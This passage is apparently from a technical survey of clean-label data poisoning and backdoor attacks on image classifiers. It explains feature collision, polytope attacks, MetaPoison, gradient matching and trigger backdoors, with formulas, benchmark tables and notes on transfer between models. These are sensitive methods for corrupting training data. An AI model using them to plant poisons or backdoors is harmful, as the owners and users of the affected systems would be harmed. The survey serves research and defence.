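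A small example shows how such a poison moves the boundary. Suppose the network produces only two features, and the training set has one dog at (−2, 0) and one fish at (2, 0). A classifier that leaves the widest possible gap between the boundary and these examples puts the boundary where the first feature is zero, with dogs on the left and fish on the right. The target image is a fish at (1.1, 1.9), which is on the fish side, so the classifier labels it correctly.

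The attacker now adds an altered photograph of a dog with features (1, 2). It has the label "dog" but lies on the fish side of the boundary, so the boundary has to move. The widest gap now runs along the line where

2 · (first feature) − 3 · (second feature) = 0

and the classifier calls an image a fish if the left side is positive. This gives −4 for both the original dog and the poison, and +4 for the training fish, so all three are on the correct side. For the target image it gives 2.2 − 5.7 = −3.5, and the classifier calls the fish a dog.

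Shafahi and colleagues tried this on Inception v3 with 900 photographs of dogs and 900 of fish. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, each using a single poison and a different target image. In half the cases the model gave the wrong class a probability of 99.6% or more. Its accuracy on other test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The boundary turned by 23 degrees on average. The attack also succeeded every time when the change was limited to 2/255, which no person would notice.

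The set-up contributed a lot to the perfect score. The last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training images, so training could always find a boundary that put the poison on the dog side. Shafahi and colleagues say that such a rate isn't possible in general. The attacker also knew every frozen weight, but didn't need to know the victim's other training images.

### When the victim retrains every layer

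A single poisoned image fails if the victim starts from the same published weights but retrains all the layers. Shafahi and colleagues tested this with a small network and CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. Before retraining, the poisoned image and the target image had almost the same features. During retraining, the network's early layers changed until the poisoned image's features were back among those of its own class. The target image's features stayed where they were, and the decision boundary hardly moved. This kind of poison relies on a flaw in the feature extractor, and training on it with its correct label repairs that flaw.

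Two additions made the attack work again. The researchers first blended a faint copy of the target image, at up to 30% opacity, into each base image:

b ← 0.3 · t + 0.7 · b

They also used about 50 poisons, each from a different base image. The network had difficulty separating all the poisons from the target image because they shared some of its content, so retraining pulled the target image into the wrong class along with them. With 50 poisons, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. The success rate was 70% for aeroplanes that the network had already found hard to classify, against 53% for randomly chosen ones.

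Despite the name "clean-label", these poisons can be visibly altered. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, show a photograph of a cat that feature collision made unrecognisable. This can happen because the formula discourages large changes but doesn't forbid them. They also point out that the victim in this experiment retrained the network on its original CIFAR-10 training images plus the poisons. Developers normally fine-tune a model on new data.

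### Surrounding the target image

Feature collision also depends on the attacker knowing the feature extractor, because two images with the same features in one network usually have different features in another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, therefore looked for a condition easier to meet in many networks at once. Their Convex Polytope attack places several poisons around the target image in feature space, at some distance from it.

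The attack works because a linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of the features. If the target image's features are exactly halfway between those of two poisons, its score is also halfway between theirs. For example, if the poisons score 0.2 and 3.0 for "dog" against "fish", the target image scores 1.6. So whenever both poisons are on the dog side, the target image is too, however far it is from them.

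The same holds for any number of poisons and any weighted average with non-negative weights that add up to one. These averages form a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat sides and poisons at its corners. Zhu and colleagues proved that if the target image lies inside the polytope, every linear classifier that assigns all the poisons to one class must also assign the target image to that class. This condition can't be weakened, because for any target image outside the polytope, some linear classifier separates it from the poisons.

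To find the poisons p_1 to p_k, the attack uses m surrogate models with feature extractors f_1 to f_m and minimises

Σ_i ‖f_i(t) − Σ_j c_ij · f_i(p_j)‖² / ‖f_i(t)‖²

The weights c_ij of the average may differ between surrogates. The division stops surrogates with large feature values from dominating the sum. The attack also switches off random parts of each surrogate at every step (dropout), which has much the same effect as using many more surrogates.

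In the main test, the victim trained a last layer on 500 CIFAR-10 images, including five poisoned ships, and the attacker wanted the resulting model to classify a frog as a ship. The victim models were new to the attacker, though most had the same design as one of the 18 surrogates. With the same surrogates, feature collision never succeeded more than 50% of the time on any victim, while Convex Polytope approached or exceeded 50% on most of them. But the perturbation bound was 25.5/255, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, and Schwarzschild and colleagues show an extremely noisy aeroplane image produced under this bound.

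*Bullseye Polytope*, by Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), corrects a weakness in this method. Once the target image is just inside the polytope, the sum above is zero and the attack has no reason to move it further in. In another network all the features shift a little, and a target image near the edge can end up outside. The remedy is to fix all the weights at 1/k:

Σ_i ‖f_i(t) − (1/k) · Σ_j f_i(p_j)‖² / ‖f_i(t)‖²

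This sum is zero only if the target image is at the centre of the poisons. To check that centring the target matters, and not just fixing the weights, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights. The attack generally worked less often when the weights were more unequal. The new attack is also faster because it doesn't search for the weights, taking 47 minutes instead of about 17 hours to make five poisons.

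Aghakhani and colleagues also designed an attack that does not require knowing the exact target photograph. They averaged the features of five pictures of the same car, taken from different angles, and centred the poisons on that average. The victim model then misclassified about half the pictures of the car from new angles, at least 16 percentage points more than when the attack used a single picture and the same number of poisons, five.

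Like feature collision, both polytope attacks work less well when the victim retrains all the layers, because their guarantee applies to a linear classifier on fixed features and retraining changes the features. Convex Polytope's success rate fell to almost zero. Zhu and colleagues partly restored it by surrounding the target image at several depths of the network at once, and the rate rose above 60% for victims with the same design as a surrogate. GoogLeNet, whose design differed more from the surrogates, was still very hard to poison. With the same multi-layer approach, the best version of Bullseye Polytope succeeded about 27 percentage points more often on average than Convex Polytope.

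All these attacks are harder still when the victim trains from scratch, because the victim's feature extractor doesn't exist yet when the attacker makes the poisons. The network learns its features from training images that include the poisons with their correct labels, so it can learn features that separate them from the target image. When Huang and colleagues put dog images altered by feature collision into CIFAR-10 and trained networks from random weights, the attack never worked, whatever the poison budget. However, Aghakhani and colleagues report one from-scratch benchmark on which Bullseye Polytope did well.

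### Looking a few steps ahead

MetaPoison goes back to the two-level problem and solves a shortened version of it. The attacker trains a surrogate on data that includes the current poisons, but follows the training for only two steps:

w_1 = w_0 − η · ∇_w L_train(w_0)

w_2 = w_1 − η · ∇_w L_train(w_1)

Here L_train is the average loss on the training images, clean and poisoned. The poisons' pixels influence both steps and therefore w_2. The attacker can compute how each pixel affects L(w_2, t, y*), the loss on the target image t with the wrong label y*, and changes the poisons to lower this loss. These poisons should move the weights slightly towards the attacker's goal each time the victim trains on them.

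Huang and colleagues found that poisons made on one surrogate worked only for that network at that stage of training, much as adversarial examples can overfit to their surrogate. They used 24 surrogates, at stages from untrained to 23 passes through the training set, and averaged the attacker's loss over all of them. After each change to the poisons, every surrogate trained for one more pass, and those that reached the end restarted from new random weights, so the poisons had to work early and late in training and from many starting points. Following the training for more than two steps would tie the poisons more closely to one run, which is a reason to stop at two.

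Huang and colleagues compared the method with feature collision on a pretrained network that the victim then retrained in full. The method reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images, without blending the target image into the poisons. The poisons stayed far from the target image in feature space, yet the retrained network moved the target image across the decision boundary. A defender who looks for training images with suspicious neighbours in feature space could therefore miss them.

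MetaPoison was also the first clean-label attack to work on deep networks trained from scratch. With 500 poisons, 1% of the training set, it succeeded between 40% and 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. The changes stayed within 8/255, apart from a slight shift in colour. The attacker needed access to the rest of the training set to train the surrogates.

The attacker can also use the method for other goals by changing the loss. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues altered pictures of birds so that the trained model would fail to recognise another bird. The attack worked on all 20 models they trained, although it used a poison budget of 10%. Someone could alter photographs of themselves in the same way to avoid later identification by a face recognition system.

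### Matching the gradient

MetaPoison takes a lot of computation because it keeps retraining many networks. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) estimate that it needs nearly 9,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training set. Their attack needs only one trained surrogate, whose weights stay fixed.

They start from the crude attack of adding the target image to the training set with the wrong label. This works because each training step then follows, in part, the gradient

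g* = ∇_w L(w, t, y*)

which lowers the loss for the wrong label. A clean-label attacker can't add that image. But the victim's training program uses the images only to compute gradients, so correctly labelled images that produce a similar gradient would have a similar effect. The gradient from the poisons is

g_p = Σ_i ∇_w L(w, x_i + δ_i, y_i)

with the sum running over the P altered images. The lengths of these gradients vary enormously during training, so the attack matches only their directions. It minimises

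B(δ) = 1 − (g* · g_p) / (‖g*‖ · ‖g_p‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. B is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

In a network with two weights, for example, g* might be (3, 4) and g_p might be (4, 3). The cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 · 5) = 0.96, so B = 0.04. A training step with η = 0.01 on the poisons changes the weights by (−0.04, −0.03). This lowers the target image's loss, computed with the wrong label, by roughly 3 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.03 = 0.24, even though the target image wasn't used in the step. If g_p were (4, −3) instead, the two products would cancel and that loss would hardly change.

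The attacker makes the poisons by selecting P images from the chosen class and giving each a random change within ε, then adjusting the changes over 250 steps to reduce B. At every step, the attacker randomly shifts, crops and sometimes flips the images, as many victims do in training, so that the poisons still work after this processing. The attacker runs the whole process from eight random starts and keeps the set with the lowest B. Unlike MetaPoison, this attack doesn't need the rest of the training set, and the surrogate can be a published model.

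Geiping and colleagues support the method with a proposition about when ordinary training also serves the attacker. Let g be the gradient of the victim's full training loss and γ the angle between g and g*. A training step of size η lowers the attacker's loss by about

η · ‖g*‖ · ‖g‖ · cos γ

as long as the step is short. Over a longer step the loss can curve upwards and cancel the gain. If a constant C limits how fast the gradient of the attacker's loss can change, the loss is sure to fall whenever

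η · C < cos γ · ‖g*‖ / ‖g‖

(The proposition prints the last fraction upside down, but the proof has it as shown here.) If the angle also stays clearly below 90 degrees from some point in training onwards, g* shrinks to zero. A victim who trains the model in the normal way then reaches a point where no small change to the weights would noticeably lower the attacker's loss.

The proposition doesn't guarantee that the attack will succeed. The attacker's loss may still be high at such a point, so the target image may keep its correct label. The attack also aligns the gradients only for the surrogate's weights, whereas the proposition requires alignment for nearly all the weights the victim passes through during training. And it aligns the gradient of the poisons alone, while the proposition concerns the gradient of the whole training set, in which 99% or more of the images are usually clean.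 The evidence that the method works is therefore experimental. The alignment stayed positive on average while a poisoned network trained, and the experiments included successful attacks on ImageNet models trained from scratch.

### Backdoors

Backdoor attackers make a model respond to a trigger rather than choosing a target image. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered an attacker who is either a company that trains the model for the victim or someone who publishes a trained network for others to download. This attacker has far more power than most poisoners and can choose the labels and even the training settings.

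In their main experiment, Gu and colleagues added a picture of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a sticky note, to photographs of US stop signs and changed the labels to "speed limit". The trained detectors then classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with the trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within three percentage points of a clean detector's 90%. They also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In another backdoored sign detector, some groups of neurons became active only when the trigger was present. After the researchers retrained that network's last layers to recognise Swedish signs, the trigger still reduced accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

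The wrong labels are the weak point of this method. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry showed this in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) with 100 relabelled images hidden among 50,000 from CIFAR-10. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, then inspected the training images whose labels it assigned the lowest probability. The first 300 or so included about 20 of the relabelled images, and their labels were plainly wrong.

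Simply adding the trigger to correctly labelled images works poorly. If the attacker wants the trigger to make the model output "bird" and puts it on pictures of birds, the model can recognise the birds without it, so training does little to link the trigger to the label. Even when Turner and colleagues added the trigger to a quarter of the images in the chosen class, the attack succeeded more than half the time for only one class out of ten.

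The researchers solved this by making the birds hard to recognise. They used a separate model to turn each picture into an adversarial example, then added the trigger and kept the correct label. Because the picture now contains misleading features, the trigger is the victim model's easiest clue to the label. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. When the researchers removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the victim model's loss on them stayed high throughout training, so the model had come to rely on the trigger. The attack depends on transfer, since a change made to fool one model has to make the image difficult for another.

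A visible patch in the training images can still reveal the attack. Turner and colleagues made the patch fainter during training and used it at full strength on the trained model, which raised success rates from as little as 20% to nearly 100%. They also had to repeat the patch in all four corners, because random cropping and flipping made a patch in one corner useless. The faint version needed at least 300 poisoned images.

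*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) keeps the trigger, a patch, out of the training data by using feature collision with a different target. The attacker puts the patch on an image from the class that the model should later misread, then alters a correctly labelled photograph from the class it should predict instead, until the photograph's features match those of the patched image. Later images that carry the patch then have features close to those of the poisons. Like ordinary feature collision, this fails against networks trained from scratch. In *Sleeper Agent* (2021), Souri, Fowl and colleagues overcame the problem by replacing feature collision with gradient matching and retraining the surrogate while they made the poisons.

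A backdoor can be hard to use because the trigger must appear in every image the attacker wants misread. At the staffed security desk, wearing the trigger could attract the guard's attention. The trigger also gives defenders a fixed pattern, which some detection methods search for.

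## Do poisoned images work on models the attacker has never seen?

Poisons made for one network usually fail when the victim trains a network with a different architecture. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested four well-known attacks that had succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time in their original set-ups. On architectures unfamiliar to the attacker, three of the four succeeded less than 20% of the time. An attacker can reduce this drop by designing poisons for several likely architectures at once, and a recent backdoor attack transfers much better.

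### What a poison has to survive

A poisoned image has to work regardless of the order of the training images and, if the victim trains from scratch, regardless of the starting weights. If 1% of the images are poisoned, a batch of 128 contains one or two of them on average, and the attacker can't know which clean images will be in the same batch. Most victims also use data augmentation, which randomly shifts, crops or mirrors an image each time it is used and so moves the attacker's finely tuned pixel changes to new positions.

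The same poisoned training set can therefore succeed in one run and fail in the next. Geiping and colleagues made ten poisoned CIFAR-10 training sets, each for a different target image, and trained eight new models on each. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the target image the chosen wrong label. With 1% of the images poisoned and ε = 16/255, their gradient-matching attack on ResNet-18 succeeded every time when neither the attacker nor the victim used augmentation. The success rate fell to 32.5% when only the victim used it, but was 91.25% when the attacker also used it while making the poisons. The attacker had to know what kind of augmentation the victim would use, but not the particular changes it would make.

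The victim may also collect only some of the poisoned images. In five ImageNet tests, Geiping and colleagues randomly removed some of the training images, both clean and poisoned, before the victim trained on the rest. All five attacks still worked with half of the images removed, and three worked with 70% removed.

The MetaPoison attack's success rate fell somewhat, but not drastically, when Huang and colleagues changed the victim's step size, batch size and augmentation without adapting the poisons. Geiping and colleagues later tested MetaPoison on ResNet-18 under their own, more realistic training conditions, again with a 1% budget and ε = 16/255. It succeeded 42.5% of the time, compared with 90% for gradient matching, 3.75% for Bullseye Polytope and 1.25% for feature collision.

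### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021) first rebuilt the original experiments for feature collision, Convex Polytope, the label-consistent backdoor and the hidden trigger backdoor. They ran 100 trials of each attack with randomly chosen images and classes, whereas the original papers had often used one fixed pair of classes and 50 trials or fewer. They then changed one condition at a time. The table gives success rates in percent.

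| Attack | Original set-up | Usual training methods | ε = 8/255 | Fine-tuning on new data | Unseen architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92 | 51 | 7 | 16 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 88 | 12 | 80 | 100 | 16 |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 86 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 86 |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 69 | 11 | 59 | 25 | 2 |

"Usual training methods" here means augmentation, rescaled inputs and stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm for image classifiers. A victim would use these without thinking about poisoning, and they weakened some attacks almost as much as a change of architecture did. (For Convex Polytope, the paper's main text gives 19% instead of 12%.)

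The label-consistent backdoor seems to be the exception in the last column, but its original setup already used two architectures. The attacker made the poisons on ResNet-18, and the victim trained a narrower network of the same family. The experiment also allowed 500 poisons with changes of up to 16/255, and the attack nearly always failed when changes were limited to 8/255.

Feature collision's 4% success rate may have little to do with the attacker not knowing the victim's architecture. The original experiment used a variant of AlexNet, a design from 2012, while the unseen victim was ResNet-18. Feature collision also succeeded 4% of the time in a separate test on ResNet-18, so it seems to fail on this network when the victim retrains every layer, whether or not the attacker knows the architecture. The hidden trigger backdoor did depend on knowing the architecture. It succeeded 18% of the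 time in the separate test and 2% when ResNet-18 was unfamiliar to the attacker.

The attacker must also know the exact target image. After the poisoned model had finished training, the researchers mirrored the target as a mild substitute for a new photograph of the same object. Feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 7%, and Convex Polytope's from 88% to 40%. The drop could be smaller in practice, because neither victim model had trained with augmentation, and a model that had seen mirrored images in training might treat an image and its mirror image more alike.

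### The same rules for every attack

Because the original set-ups differed so much, Schwarzschild and colleagues also designed a common benchmark with ε = 8/255. In its fine-tuning test on CIFAR-10, the victim takes a feature extractor trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes, and trains only a new last layer on 2,500 images, including 25 poisons. The attacker has one ResNet-18 extractor, and the victim uses either that extractor, a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2. In the second test, the victim trains from scratch on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, 500 of them poisoned. The benchmark also includes similar tests on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs.

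| Success rate (%) | CIFAR-10: known extractor | CIFAR-10: unseen extractor | CIFAR-10: from scratch | TinyImageNet: known extractor | TinyImageNet: unseen extractor | TinyImageNet: from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex Polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |
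| Label-consistent backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Hidden trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |

Bullseye Polytope's success rate falls from 85% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker doesn't know the extractor. An attacker who does know it has both its architecture and its exact weights, so the benchmark doesn't measure how well the poisons would work on another ResNet-18 with different weights.

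Adding more poisons helped little without better surrogate models. With 250 poisons in the fine-tuning set, as many images as a whole class contains, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time on the known extractor but only 17% on unseen ones. Making the poisons on several architectures at once raised the success rate on unseen extractors to 69% for feature collision, and from 5% to 37% for Convex Polytope.

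Bullseye Polytope's 44% on TinyImageNet is the best from-scratch result in the table, but the victim model was a VGG16, the same architecture as the attacker's surrogate. The figure also comes from only 25 trials, so its lead over gradient matching could easily be due to chance.

### Gradient matching on other architectures

Geiping and colleagues tested their poisons on CIFAR-10 against models trained from scratch. Poisons made on a single ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time on new ResNet-18 models, 36% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. With four ResNet-18 surrogates instead of one, the rates were 55%, 37% and 7%, so the extra surrogates helped mainly against other ResNet-18 models.

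With six surrogates, two of each architecture, the success rate on VGG11 rose to 35%, compared with 49% on ResNet-18 and 38% on MobileNetV2. VGG11 was no longer unseen in this test, because the attacker had trained two copies of it. The result still matters for security, because many developers choose from a few popular architectures, and an attacker who includes the right one among the surrogates doesn't need the victim's weights.

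The choice of surrogate also affects how well poisons transfer. In Huang and colleagues' 2020 experiments, MetaPoison images made on ResNet20 succeeded more than 70% of the time on two other architectures, VGG13 and a six-layer convolutional network. Poisons made on VGG13 did much worse on ResNet20. The researchers suggest that this may be because their VGG13 lacked batch normalisation, a step that rescales a network's intermediate values during training. The victim models trained without augmentation, so the 70% isn't comparable with the benchmark figures.

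On ImageNet, gradient matching succeeded for eight of ten target images, with a poison budget of 0.05% and ε = 8/255. Geiping and colleagues made the poisons on a published ResNet-18 in less than four hours on a GPU, and the victim trained a new ResNet-18 from scratch for each target. The result shows that poisons can survive a full training run on more than a million images, but the attacker had prepared for the victim's architecture. The researchers also report successful attacks between different ImageNet architectures, with twice the budget and twice the perturbation bound.

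### A commercial service as the victim

Google's Cloud AutoML was a harder test because it trained a classifier on a customer's images without revealing the architecture or the training procedure. Huang and colleagues uploaded a copy of CIFAR-10 containing poisons made on ResNet20, and trained two models for each of ten target birds. When 0.5% of the training images were poisoned, more than 15% of the attacks succeeded.

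Geiping and colleagues later uploaded a poisoned version of ImageNet to the service and tried to make it classify an otter as a Labrador retriever. They trained five models on the same data. The wrong label ranked first in one model and in the top five in all of them. By the standard they used elsewhere, the attack succeeded in one run of five. The poisons evidently affected every run, but the test used a single target image, and ε was 32/255, four times the benchmark's bound. In both experiments the researchers knew all of the training data because they supplied it themselves, although they knew nothing about the model.

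### Why a percentage says little about the poison budget

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, so a budget of 0.05% is about 640 images. Gradient matching takes all its poisons from one class, so the attacker has to alter about half of the images in an average class. The ImageNet test on Cloud AutoML used a budget of 0.1%, which is about as many images as a whole class contains. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a budget of 1% there affects a smaller share of the class, just a tenth.

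The same percentage of poisoned images can also produce very different success rates depending on the size of the training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested attacks under common rules, keeping the budget at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images with 5 poisons to 50,000 images with 500 poisons. They found no steady trend across the attacks. Convex Polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 26%, while feature collision's rose from 46% to 78%, reversing their ranking. The label-consistent backdoor's success rate stayed at or below 10% up to 200 poisons, then rose to 92% at 500.

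Gradient matching also succeeded less often when there were more target images. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it succeeded 90% of the time for one target image. When the same poisons had to work for several target images, it succeeded on 65% of them with two targets and 36% with four. A useful description of a poisoning budget therefore includes the number of poisons, the sizes of the training set and the affected class, and the number of target images.

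### What newer tests have found

These results date from 2020 and 2021, and all the known victims were convolutional networks. A recent retest of gradient matching suggests that its averages hide large differences between target images. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked 100 aeroplane pictures from CIFAR-10, trying all nine wrong labels for each, with a budget of 1%. They tested each of the 900 attacks on eight newly trained models and found an average success rate of 78.94%. About 59% of the attacks worked on all eight models, but 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

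To find out which images are hard to poison, the researchers trained 100 clean models and checked each model's answer for every image after each of 40 passes through the training set. An image's score is the share of its 4,000 answers that were correct. Images with low scores presumably lie close to a boundary between classes, where a small change is enough to get them misclassified. The attack succeeded 47% of the time for the 50 aeroplane images with the highest scores and 94% of the time for the 50 with the lowest.

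Some of the easy successes need hardly any poisoning. The clean model already gave the attacker's chosen label in 1,135 of 9,000 pairs of image and wrong label across all ten classes, and Xu and colleagues removed these before comparing the labels. The score is also better at identifying extremes than at ranking ordinary images. In a random sample of 200 aeroplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.14, and on TinyImageNet it didn't predict success consistently.

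A second measure takes account of the wrong label y* that the attacker wants. Starting from a clean model's weights w, it is the smallest η for which a model with the weights

w − η · ∇_w L(w, t, y*)

gives the target image t that label. This is one training step on the mislabelled target image, and a larger η means that the model has to change more. In eight of the ten classes, the wrong label that was hardest to produce had a larger average η than the easiest one. For horses and cats it was the other way round.

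The architecture made a large difference too, even though the attacker knew it. On VGG-13, gradient matching succeeded every time for the images with the lowest scores, but only 9% to 22% of the time for those with the highest, depending on the wrong label the attacker wanted. Xu and colleagues didn't test unseen architectures because they wanted to measure the strongest possible threat. They cite the 2021 benchmark as evidence that attacks become much less effective when the attacker has to rely on surrogate models. Their results suggest that the older successes were less uniform than they appeared, but don't update the figures for an attacker who has to guess the architecture.

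*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) provides newer evidence on backdoors in vision transformers. Its attack, Eminence, uses a faint pattern over the whole image as the trigger. The attacker adjusts the pattern on a surrogate model until adding it gives images from all classes similar features. The victim model then learns to associate those features with the attacker's chosen class from a few correctly labelled training images that carry the pattern.

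They made the trigger on ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and tested it on three transformer-type models and three image datasets. Even when the attacker knew neither the victim's architecture nor its data, the clean-label version succeeded 87% to 98% of the time. Knowing both raised the range only to 94% to 100%. The attack poisoned 0.01% of the training images, or five of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. With the same share poisoned, Narcissus, the next best backdoor in their comparison, succeeded 39% of the time on CIFAR-10.

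The attack has an advantage over targeted poisoning because the attacker also alters the image that the finished model classifies. The pattern added to that image already moves its features where the attacker wants them, so the poisons only have to attach a label to that place. The pattern can't be too faint, though. Feng and colleagues mixed it into the picture with a weight between 5% and 20%, and success was modest at 5% but close to 100% at 20%. At a weight of 20%, a pattern that uses the full range of pixel values can change a value by up to 51 steps out of 255, more than six times the bound in the 2021 benchmark.

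## Why does an attack built on one model work on another?

An attack transfers when a change that raises the surrogate model's loss also raises the victim's. For small changes, this depends on how steeply the victim's loss can rise and how closely the two models' gradients align. Demontis and colleagues derived a formula for this relationship and tested it with both adversarial examples and poisons. It is harder to explain why separately trained models have similar gradients, but the explanation with the most evidence is that they learn the same faint patterns from their training images.

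### The angle between two gradients

Let g be the gradient of the victim's loss with respect to the pixels of an image, and ĝ the surrogate's gradient for the same image. A small change δ to the image raises the victim's loss by about

δ · g

which is each pixel's change times the matching entry of g, added up over all pixels. The attacker doesn't know g, so they choose the δ that makes δ · ĝ as large as possible. In the simplest version of the derivation, ε limits the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) instead of the change to each pixel value. The best choice is then to go the full distance along the surrogate's gradient:

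δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

With this δ, the victim's loss rises by about

ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖ = ε · ‖g‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The size of the surrogate's gradient cancels out, so only its direction matters. In a white-box attack the surrogate is the victim itself, the angle is zero, and the loss rises by ε · ‖g‖. No other change of the same length can do better, as long as the approximation holds.

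Suppose ε = 0.5, the victim's gradient has size 4, and the cosine is 0.3. A white-box attack adds 0.5 × 4 = 2.0 to the loss, while a transferred attack adds 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the victim gave the correct class a probability of 90%, the white-box attack lowers it to about 12% and the transferred attack to about 49%. To do as much damage as the white-box attack, the transferred change would have to be more than three times as long.

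A cosine of 0.3 between two gradients with so many entries is far higher than chance would produce. For an image with 150,528 values, the cosine between g and a random direction is typically about 1/388, or 0.0026.

The usual bound on each pixel value gives a similar result. The attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of the surrogate's sign, and the victim's loss rises by

ε · Σ_i sign(ĝ_i) · g_i

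Pixels where the two gradients have the same sign increase the loss, and the others reduce it. For example, if g is (3, −1) and ĝ is (1, 2), the signs agree only for the first pixel. The loss rises by ε · (3 − 1) = 2ε, while a white-box attack would raise it by 4ε.

The formula is accurate only for small changes or nearly linear models. It also treats every attack as a single step, so it predicts the same result for all attacks between the same two models. But in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, success against the same vision transformer depended heavily on the method used to find the change.

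### What makes a good surrogate

Demontis and colleagues use three measures to study transfer, including gradient size and gradient alignment. Gradient size, ‖g‖, depends only on the victim and shows how much damage a small change could do. Stronger regularisation, which usually means penalising large weights during training, tends to reduce it. Gradient alignment, the cosine in the formula, depends on both models. Researchers can compute it quickly without running an attack, but a real attacker can't compute it because it requires the victim's gradient.

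Variability measures how much the surrogate's loss on an image depends on the particular training images it happened to learn from. It is the variance

V = mean(L²) − (mean(L))²

with the means taken over surrogates trained on different samples from the same source. If V is large, a change that raises the loss of one such surrogate may do little to another. An attack on that surrogate can therefore end up exploiting an accident of its training set, which is the overfitting that Dong and colleagues had described in iterated attacks.

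The same reasoning applies to poisons meant to cause general damage. The attacker now wants to raise the trained model's loss on clean validation images, L_val, by changing the pixels of a poison p. To find the gradient, Demontis and colleagues use the fact that training ends where the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights is zero. If p changes, the weights have to move to a new point where that gradient is zero. This gives

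∇_p L_val = −(∇_p ∇_w L_train) · (∇²_w L_train)⁻¹ · ∇_w L_val

The last factor describes how the weights affect the loss on clean images. The first two describe how the weights move when the poison's pixels change. The attacker computes this gradient for the surrogate, and the poison's effect on the victim again depends on the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the victim's. (The targeted poisons of Geiping and colleagues also rely on aligned gradients, but those are gradients with respect to the weights, not the pixels.)

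### Tests on digits, malware and faces

To test how adversarial examples transfer, Demontis and colleagues trained models to tell handwritten 8s from 9s. The victim and surrogate models learned from separate sets of 5,900 images each, and the attacker sent no queries to the victim. The researchers used six kinds of classifier, including linear models, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees), and trained a simpler and a more complex version of each, mostly by varying the regularisation.

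In all five kinds of model that a gradient attack could handle, the simpler version was harder to fool in a white-box attack and was also the better surrogate, meaning that attacks built on it transferred better. Both differences were statistically significant. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data worked about as well. When two models' gradients were better aligned, the adversarial changes built on each were more similar, and attacks transferred between them came closer to doing as much damage as a white-box attack.

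Random forests have no gradient, but attacks built on other models fooled them easily. One tree classified a digit as an 8 if one pixel was above 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An attack that changes nearly every pixel slightly is likely to cross at least one such threshold in each tree.

The second test used Android apps, which the models classified as malicious or legitimate from 5,000 yes-or-no properties, such as the permissions an app asks for. The attacker could add up to 30 properties but not remove any, so that the malware would keep working. The main results were the same, except that random forests were much harder to fool because the attack changed so few properties.

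In the poisoning experiments, which used 500 training digits and up to 125 added poisons, the best surrogates were usually about as complex as the victim, rather than the simplest ones. Gradient alignment was still associated with transfer, but low variability no longer helped much, and for support vector machines higher variability was even associated with better transfer. Demontis and colleagues explain that the poisoning loss varies little between training samples for most classifiers, so alignment matters more. Poisons made on a surrogate sometimes did more damage than poisons made on the victim itself, probably because the surrogate's smoother loss made effective poisons easier to find.

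A poisoning test on photographs of six famous people mostly agreed, but simple and complex surrogates didn't differ significantly. The poisoning tests used neural networks only as victims, because the researchers had no efficient way to compute this kind of poison on them. The results may therefore not hold for targeted poisoning of deep networks.

Simple surrogates probably work better for adversarial examples because their loss is smoother. A complex model can bend its decision boundary around individual training images, which creates many of the small local peaks that make iterated attacks overfit. The attacker usually has to change an image more before a simple surrogate misclassifies it, but the direction of that change depends less on the training sample and more on the difference between the classes. Averaging the gradients of several surrogates helps for much the same reason.

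This comparison is valid only between classifiers of the same kind, so it doesn't show, for instance, that a linear model is a better surrogate than a neural network.

### Real but fragile patterns

If two models have similar gradients because of what they learned from the data, the data must contain patterns that are useful for classification but easy to change. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs contain many of them. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

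the average of y · f(x) is above zero

and robust if this average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A fragile feature is useful but not robust.

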